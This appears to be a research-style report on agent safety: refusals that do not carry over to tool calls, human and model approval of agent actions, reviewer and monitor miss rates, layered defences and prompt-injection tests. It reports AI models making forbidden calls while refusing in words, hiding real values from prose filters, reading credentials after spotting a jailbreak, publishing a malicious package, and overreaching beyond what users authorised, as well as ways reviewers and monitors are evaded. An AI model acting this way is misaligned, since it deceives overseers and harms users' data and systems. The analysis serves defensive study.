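Developers can train a model for output formats that don't allow a refusal in words. Zhang and colleagues used preference training to teach three small models to prefer a refusal in words to harmless code, and harmless code to harmful code, when responding to malicious requests. If the format rules out a refusal, the model should fall back on harmless code.

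The harmless responses were ordinary snippets from a public collection of code, unrelated to the request. Each request was paired with five different snippets so that the model wouldn't learn a single stock reply. The training also included 40,000 normal coding tasks to preserve the models' skills.

The middle three columns of this table give the share of malicious requests that produced harmful output when the models could write only code. The last column gives the share of ordinary coding problems solved on the first try, before and after the new training.

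| Model | Original | Trained to refuse in words | Trained to fall back on harmless code | Coding problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 83.1% | 77.4% | 5.6% | 68.6% → 66.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.3% | 45.5% | 5.6% | 49.3% → 51.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.7% | 46.6% | 7.9% | 53.7% → 46.9% |

Training the first model to refuse in words cut harmful answers from 28.4% to 5.4% when it could use words, but very little of that improvement carried over to code. The new training carried over much better, and attackers who adapted to it succeeded at most 12.6% of the time. Zhang and colleagues call the drop in coding ability acceptable, but Llama lost almost seven percentage points, which is a lot for a coding assistant. They didn't apply the training to any large model.

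This remedy also hides the refusal, because the program receives valid code with no sign that the model has declined. Someone whose legitimate request the model misjudged would get a baffling answer, and an automated pipeline might run the unrelated snippet. A refusal field is better wherever a provider can offer one. The training is most useful for open-weight models, because whoever runs the model also controls the output format.

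### Pipelines that keep only the command

A refusal can also be lost after the model has written it. Many agents' replies contain both prose and a tool call, and the harness acts only on the call. If the model writes "I shouldn't export these records without approval" but includes the export call in the same reply, the harness exports the records. If the model refuses and includes no command, a pipeline that expects a command may treat the reply as a formatting error and keep prompting the model until it gets one.

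In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured how often a model's words and actions conflict. They gave six models simulated tools for work in fields such as finance, education and law, and requested data the models shouldn't access, often using jailbreaks to disguise the request. The models ran with a neutral prompt and with one that told them to verify authorisation before calling any tool. A third prompt encouraged tool use. The last two columns give the share of all runs in which the model refused in words but made a forbidden call.

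| Model | No forbidden call, neutral prompt | No forbidden call, safety prompt | Refused but called, neutral prompt | Refused but called, safety prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 21% | 7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 4% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 4% | 7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 8% | 6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 7% | 4% |

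Even with the safety prompt, the models did this 219 times, or in about 5% of runs. With the prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 79.3% of the runs in which it refused.

Cartagena and Teixeira describe the refusal and the call as simultaneous, but they scored only the model's final message, after all its tool calls had finished. Some models may have opened a record and then refused to reveal it because of what it contained. A late refusal can still protect data that the model has read, but it can't prevent a deletion or a bank transfer that has already happened.

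They also attribute most of Claude's advantage to avoiding tools rather than to better judgement. That seems ungenerous, because any call to a data tool counted as forbidden in most of the test's domains, so avoiding the tools was the right response.

GPT-5.2 sometimes replaced sensitive details in its prose with "[REDACTED]" while sending the real values in a tool call. A filter that read only the prose would have approved those replies, so filters have to inspect tool-call arguments too.

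### Why a refusal in chat may not carry over

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) examined what models do when they refuse a request in chat and then get a similar request with tools available. It tested five open-weight models in separate runs. Of the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe tool call.

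Some of the difference in refusals may come from the wording, because the versions with tools also named the tools to use. In a chat, "I can't do that" may also mean only that the model has no access to the account. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) counts such statements separately from refusals on grounds of harm. Combining the two would overstate the gap, because a model that declined only for lack of a tool would comply once it had one.

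Gupta and colleagues also searched the models' internal activity for a pattern associated with refusing. The pattern was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring it to its level in chat prevented 13% to 90% of unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. Stronger adjustments stopped nearly all unsafe calls but also suppressed harmless ones or garbled the output. The pattern could be useful for monitoring, but adjusting it is a crude way to control an agent.

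Safety instructions helped some models much more than others. They reduced the rate of unsafe calls after a chat refusal from 25% to 3% in Gemma 3 27B, but only from 25% to 23% in Mistral 7B. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), which tested models that work with images, suggests another partial remedy. The harness can repeat the original request and image just before the final answer, since the harmful request becomes less prominent as tool results pile up. This can improve that answer, but it can't undo earlier tool calls.

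All of this evidence comes from models older or smaller than today's best, so the rates may have fallen. Developers should still test refusals with the tools connected and count what the model does, including the calls that software blocks. Counting only completed transfers would have made the problem look half as large in one set of tests by Yu and colleagues. Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases when software blocked such transfers, and completed one in 41% of cases when nothing did.

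A harness can also hold back every tool call in a reply until it has checked the prose for a refusal. Simple text patterns might find most refusals, since the patterns Cartagena and Teixeira used agreed with a judging model 97.1% of the time. The check works only if the refusal comes in the same reply as the call or in an earlier one.

Blocking forbidden calls doesn't require detecting a refusal. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, fixed rules that blocked these calls and removed personal data from tool results cut the share of runs that leaked such data by 6 to 31 percentage points with the neutral prompt. They found no sign that the rules deterred models from attempting forbidden calls, but their measure could hardly have detected deterrence, because it counted a run as unsafe after one forbidden attempt and a model learned about the rules only when they blocked a call.

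In one run, Claude identified a request as a jailbreak and decided not to help bypass security. It still tried to read four production credentials, reasoning that the tools had their own access controls and that it could "let the access controls handle" permission. The rules were on in that run and blocked all four reads. In the runs without them, the tools would have returned the credentials.

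## Who approves an action: people and reviewing models compared

Fixed rules blocked those four credential reads because someone had decided beforehand that the credentials were off limits. Other actions are harder to decide on in advance. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a project's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, chose those whose names matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A rule against deleting branches would have blocked what the user asked for, and a rule allowing it would have put colleagues' work at risk.

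A person or a model has to judge what the user meant. Coding agents have usually stopped to ask the user, but several can now ask a second, reviewing model instead, as Claude Code does in auto mode. Since version 2.1.283, interactive terminal sessions start in auto mode by default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

### How people answer permission prompts

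Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's March 2026 figures, and 97% according to its August figures. Most prompts concern safe commands, so these rates don't prove that people are careless. If one action in a hundred should be rejected, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, though people can reject a plan for reasons other than safety.

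In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 users of coding agents about seven types of action, including destructive commands and reading secrets. Of these users, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was nearly as high, 61%, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote.

Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. They don't claim that awareness causes carelessness, and all of these answers describe what developers remember doing.

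Frequent prompts are part of the problem because they cause approval fatigue, where people who see the same question all day stop reading it. Prompts can also give users too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links user review to 105 of the 290 problem reports it examines. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt was inadequate because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

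### One dangerous command per session

For a study published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and they knew that they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it never ran anything dangerous. Auto mode judged the same commands, and Anthropic's published counts give this breakdown:

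| | Model blocked | Model allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 | 1,053 |

People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed flat. Some of the human decline may be a selection effect, since testers who click quickly also reach more prompts.

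The testers worked in an artificial setting and weren't protecting their own code, so they may have been less careful than developers at work, although knowing about the evaluation could have made them more careful. Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to support making auto mode the default. The study also measured only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Still, these weaknesses would have to be very large to explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

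The kind of command matters more for interpreting the result. Recognising a clearly dangerous command mostly takes attention, and a model doesn't get tired. In the branch case, the person has the advantage of knowing what they meant, which the study didn't test.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This comparison is weaker because people may choose manual approval for riskier work. For example, *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure.

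### How the reviewing model decides

Claude Code would handle the branch deletion like this:

1. Fixed rules run first. A deny rule blocks an action, and an ask rule sends it to the user. Tools that only read go ahead, as do edits to files in the project folder. The deletion is a shell command that matches none of these, so it goes to the reviewing model.
2. The model answers with a single token, yes or no, under an instruction to err towards blocking. Most actions pass this quick filter and run.
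3. If the filter flags the action, the model gets the same input again and reasons before it decides. It checks the action against more than twenty default rules about what to block, then against the exceptions, and then against what the user asked for. The user never mentioned branches on the shared server, so the model should block the deletion.
4. The agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to look for a safer way, without trying to get round it. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

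The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations because they could lead the reviewer to a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It also withholds tool results, because injected instructions usually arrive in them. A separate check scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

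Anthropic also tried showing the reviewer other combinations of information. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes further than the user wanted. The reviewer had the fewest misses when it saw only the actions, but it then blocked things the user had plainly requested.

If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job abc123, a reviewer that can't see tool results can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up. OpenAI's reviewer for Codex, by contrast, can read shortened tool results and run its own queries.

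### What the reviewer misses

Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| | Benign actions blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step reviews only the actions that the filter flagged, and it can clear them. This reduces wrong blocks but adds misses when the step clears a harmful action. At a wrong-block rate of 0.4%, an agent that takes 500 actions would have about two wrongly blocked, which is tolerable if it can continue another way.

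The 17% comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also exclude overreach that nobody noticed, because they came from sessions where an Anthropic employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the reviewer took this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. In other cases, the reviewer took the user's earlier approval of one similar action as consent. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

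OpenAI's reviewer handles a narrower set of actions, because Codex runs most commands in a sandbox without asking for approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, of which 720 needed to go outside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. Codex found a safer way after four of the denials and asked the user after the other three. In a separate test, the reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions, but OpenAI generated those cases artificially, so the figure doesn't show that OpenAI's reviewer is better than Anthropic's.

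### An 81% miss rate on ambiguous tasks

The first independent test of auto mode gave a far worse result. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, ran Claude Code on 128 tasks that involved cancelling computing jobs, deleting stored files, deleting branches or restarting services. Some requests identified the exact target, while others were vague, such as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". Each environment contained both permitted targets and similar ones that the agent had to leave alone, such as another person's job for the same ticket.

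The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond what the answer key permitted:

| | Out-of-scope actions | Allowed | Miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All actions | 142 | 115 | 81.0% |
| Actions the model reviewed | 91 | 64 | 70.3% |
| File edits, which it never reviewed | 51 | 51 | 100% |

File edits account for nearly half of the misses. Claude Code lets an agent edit files in the project folder because the developer can check the changes later. In the test, the agent sometimes couldn't find the command for deleting a stored file, so it edited the project file that listed the stored files, which had the same effect. Few real storage systems work this way, but many companies configure their servers through project files.

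Even among the actions it reviewed, the model missed 70.3% of the bad ones and blocked 31.9% of the good ones. Ji and colleagues say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17% figure, because Anthropic measured accidental overreach in ordinary work, while their own study deliberately tested the boundary of what the user had authorised.

A later study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), explains more of the difference. It used the same tasks with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions that the agents sent for review, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor any tool result. For example, the answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the user never mentioned ownership in the request.

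The researchers then added one sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and component it covered, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again:

| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved | With scope stated | Permitted actions blocked | With scope stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

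Both kinds of error fell, although the drop in Codex's wrong blocks could be chance. Li and Zhao's claim that the model's input lacks the user's authority was largely true of these tasks. Adding the missing limits helped the agents as well as the reviewers. In 384 complete reruns with the scope stated, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. But Yang and colleagues took the added sentences from the answer key, and real users will leave things out.

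Stronger reviewing models did not make up for the missing information. Codex and Qwen Code failed to block about as many harmful actions as before. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because Claude Opus 5.5 refused every request that reached the reasoning step, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Wrong blocks on a separate set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

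Many of the approvals counted as misses were real failures by Anthropic's standard, even though nobody had stated the rule. Anthropic instructs its reviewer to treat whatever the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and its examples of cases to block include vague requests to clean up branches and cancel a job. The 81% is a poor estimate of how often auto mode fails in ordinary work, but it is good evidence that the reviewer often fills gaps in a request with a guess.

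### Which decisions to leave to people

The user could fill those gaps if they still read the question. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a person five actions a day with one that sends five hundred, and argues that the second can be less safe. The figures from Anthropic's testers show how this could happen. A system that refers every dangerous action to a tired person who stops 5% of them would prevent less harm than one that refers only half to someone alert enough to stop 17% of those, because the second system would stop 8.5% overall. Both rates are low, so it also matters which questions the person is asked and what information each one includes.

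Companies that use auto mode leave some decisions to people. According to Vorwerck, a platform engineering manager at Garner Health set it not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. Anthropic selected these customers for its blog, but this practice matches Anthropic's general advice to review high-stakes changes to production systems by hand. An ask rule can enforce such a checkpoint because it runs before the reviewing model and always prompts the user when a command matches.

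For the branch deletion, a useful prompt would list each branch and its owner. Another approach is to run the command first and let the approver judge what it did. The test system in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) does this and undoes the command if the approver blocks it. That could work for deleted files, but not for sent emails.

Even attentive reviewers may miss defects. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people who supervised an agent's work. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, however many defects they caught. Attackers may also target reviewers directly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind work on anticipated attacks that would tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

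### Outside the agent, but still probabilistic

Like a policy engine, a reviewing model runs separately from the agent, and its developer can keep it from seeing the agent's arguments. But its decision comes from a language model, so it is a probabilistic control. When Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 out-of-scope actions to Claude Code's reviewer three times, it missed 13, then 10, then 16.

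The companies also describe review by a model as falling short of a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues write that their reviewer gives up determinism for expressivity, and they don't expect such systems to provide deterministic guarantees. In August 2026 Johann Rehberger reported getting Claude Code to run an attacker's code in auto mode. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, he paraphrased Anthropic's reply as calling the mode "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee".

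Auto mode's settings include both kinds of control, under easily confused names. A `hard_deny` entry describes in ordinary language something the reviewer must never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. The user's consent can't override it, but the reviewer still has to recognise that an action fits the description. A `permissions.deny` rule blocks matching actions before they reach the reviewer, and Anthropic tells companies to use these rules for anything that must never run.

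## Whether several layers are safer than one

Claude Code can combine a trained model, a reviewing model, fixed rules and a sandbox. Security engineers call this defence in depth, and they expect each layer to stop some of what the others miss. Nuclear plants use the same principle. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that AI safety needs it too, because no single technique is reliable enough. But developers rarely work out how much protection an extra layer adds, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out.

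### Multiplying miss rates

Suppose an attack has to get past two layers. The chance that both miss it is

P(both miss) = m₁ × P(layer 2 misses, given that layer 1 missed),

where m₁ is the first layer's miss rate. If each layer misses 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, 1% get through. If both layers miss exactly the same attacks, 10% get through, and the second layer adds nothing.

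Most real pairs probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula that includes the correlation ρ between the two layers' failures:

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, the share that gets past both is 1% + 9% × ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With a correlation of 0.4, 4.6% of attacks get through. The second layer is still worth having, since it stops more than half of the attacks that get past the first. But a developer who multiplied the two miss rates would expect only 1% to get through.

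### Two models often miss the same action

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested the multiplication on 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. The layers were a set of 174 text patterns and four language models that each judged the actions separately. These results are for the patterns and two Claude models:

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
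| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text patterns and one model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Each model missed 59 dangerous actions. When one model missed an action, the other also missed it about half the time. The patterns missed only 7 of the 59 actions that their paired model missed, close to their usual miss rate.

Yang also calculates how many independent layers would give the same protection as each combination. If an action referred to a person counts as not stopped, two models protected as well as 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and all four together as well as 1.65. The patterns combined with a single model protected as well as 1.9 to 2.1. Using models from different companies helped very little.

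A layer's own accuracy poorly predicted how much protection it added to the other layers. Extra patterns for cloud services cut the pattern set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they stopped nothing that any group of three models had missed.

These results don't show that a list of patterns is enough. Nobody adapted attacks to the layers, and an attacker who knew the patterns could write an action that matched none of them. The patterns missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in unfamiliar work, such as cloud administration. On another team's collection of risky commands, every layer missed most cases, and the patterns' failures overlapped much more with the models' than in the main data. Yang found no correlation between patterns and models in the main data but had too few shared misses to establish independence. The study didn't test sandboxes, but their failures probably have even less in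 common with a model's, because a sandbox doesn't have to interpret a command.

The results also depend on whether people stop the dangerous actions a model refers to them. One judge, GPT-5.5, missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if every referral counts as a stop and 9.8% if none does. The higher figure is probably more accurate for routine approvals, since the testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

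Alotaibi and Ahmed studied seven safeguards against requests for harmful text, using two older open-weight models. The safeguards' failures were correlated, largely because some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others. Combining the results of separate tests underestimated how many attacks got past the full stack, in every comparison precise enough to tell. It also underestimated how many harmless test prompts the stack would refuse, giving 60% when the actual figure was 83%. False alarms accumulate because any one layer can block a request.

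*Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (November 2026) still calls it a "key unanswered question" whether an agent's protective layers fail independently enough to provide real assurance.

### The Trajectory Labs test

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex against prompt injection in a study that Anthropic commissioned. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or a leak of sensitive data.

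When Codex ran with full access, 137 of 720 attacks (19.03%) succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. With Auto-review, the setting that uses a reviewing model, 42 (5.83%) succeeded. So roughly three in ten of the attacks that succeeded against the model alone also got past the added protection, though this is an estimate because the two figures come from separate runs.

The test measured the sandbox and the reviewing model together, so the improvement can't be attributed to the reviewer alone. Full access removes Codex's sandbox, while Auto-review keeps the sandbox's limits on files and networks. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer replaces only the person who would otherwise approve requests to go outside the sandbox.

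It also shows why multiplying rates from separate tests is risky. Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's evaluation, the reviewer denied 99.3% of synthetic injection cases involving outside code, stolen secrets or uploads. A 0.7% miss rate would have let through about one of the 137 attacks, far fewer than 42. The gap doesn't measure correlation, because the attacks were different and some of the browser actions may never have reached the reviewer. But a developer who multiplied the rates would have badly underestimated the risk.

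The Claude results are weak evidence for the value of layers, although Anthropic presents them as illustrating defence in depth. Without auto mode, attacks on its latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. With auto mode, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. If the average covers the same three models, that is two successes in 2,160 attempts, and a fall from two to zero could easily be chance. The models resisted nearly every attack on their own, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop.

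Even zero successes in 720 attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4% if the attempts were independent. The uncertainty is larger because ten tries at the same scenario are not independent.

The comparison between companies has other limits. The attacks were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't in the results. They were new to every model tested, but they may have suited some models better than others, and Anthropic may have trained away the weaknesses they exploited. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, so the test left out safeguards in the companies' browser extensions. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results, and both companies have since released newer models.

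Auto mode had a perfect score. Weeks later, however, Johann Rehberger reported an attack that he says works 80% of the time, according to Willison (2026) in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*.

### When every layer trusts the user

In Anthropic's February phishing exercise, an employee pasted a stranger's prompt and Claude leaked the machine's credentials in 24 of 25 runs. More layers of the same kind would probably have made little difference. Anthropic explains that its model-based defences judge actions against what the user wants. Here the user had apparently asked Claude to send the credentials, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. A permission prompt would have gone to the same employee the email had already deceived.

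OpenAI's reviewer also approves some risky actions when the user explicitly requests them. This is usually sensible, because a reviewer that ignored user requests would block a lot of legitimate work. But if several layers all rely on the user's judgment, they can all fail at once when someone tricks the user, even if each one resists instructions planted in a web page well.

Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and the network would have worked, because they apply no matter who makes the request. Auto mode's `hard_deny` rule blocks sending secrets outside the company even if the user consents, which removes the shared assumption for this kind of harm.

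Fixed rules can share a weakness too. In the EchoLeak attack, one email got past a classifier and two deterministic controls whose rules were too narrow.

### When a monitor believes the agent

Layers can also fail together because they share information. After Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests, Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Monitors that read the models' reasoning would have missed the most serious one, in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package. They treated the environment as simulated because of the model's reasoning. The classifiers in auto mode, which don't receive the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three incidents.

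This supports Anthropic's decision to withhold the agent's messages and tool results from auto mode's reviewer. A planted instruction has to get past a scan of the tool results, take over the agent, and then produce an action that looks acceptable to a reviewer that was never given the instruction. Anthropic says these layers "compound", which is plausible, but its account doesn't include a measurement of how often both fail together.

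Withholding information also leaves the reviewer with less context. Anthropic has supplied some of the missing context from other sources, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer with synthetic attacks before and after these changes, and the overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

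### How layers can weaken one another

The calculations so far assume that adding a layer leaves the others unchanged. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan warned that adding guards at nuclear sites could backfire. Don Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, summarises two of the psychological reasons. People check less carefully when they know that others are checking, and they take more risks when they feel protected. Norman adds that dedicated workers will defeat controls that stop them from doing their work.

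These effects don't necessarily outweigh the benefit of another layer. In one of Sagan's models, each added guard makes every guard 15 percentage points less effective, so a force of six is useless. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed that this doesn't happen if each added guard instead removes 15% of every guard's remaining effectiveness. Nobody had published data on which version was more realistic.

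Many users of coding agents, like Norman's dedicated workers, work around safeguards that get in their way. OpenAI found that frustrated users switched to full access, which removes the sandbox, or wrote rules that let any Python command run outside it. Before auto mode became the default, Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. An approval step that interrupts people too often can therefore lead them to turn off other protections as well. A reviewing model may help. With Auto-review, Codex stops for a person's approval about 200 times less often, so users have less reason to turn the sandbox off.

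Developers who trust a sandbox may also deliberately weaken other layers. Anthropic writes that "a tight perimeter also means you can relax oversight", and it provides a container setup in which Claude Code can run without approvals. This is reasonable as long as the perimeter holds, but it didn't hold in the cybersecurity tests that reached real companies. The prompts for those tests hadn't specified which systems were off limits, and Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after such tests had finished.

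### Isolation and visibility

The virtual machine that confines Claude Cowork also keeps out the security software that companies use to monitor their computers. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* explains that new sessions now run by default on Anthropic's servers, where that software can't observe them either. Companies therefore depend on Anthropic for much of their evidence about what Cowork did.

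Similarly, Codex's reviewer doesn't check actions that stay inside the sandbox. The sandbox limits the damage they can do, but the agent could still ruin files in the project folder. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could act inside the sandbox without review, and recommend additional monitoring, including of the model's reasoning.

Security staff can monitor an agent while it stays confined. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) describes virtual-machine introspection, in which a privileged monitor observes the isolated system from outside. But the monitor has access across the boundary, so a flaw in it could give an attacker a way out of the virtual machine.
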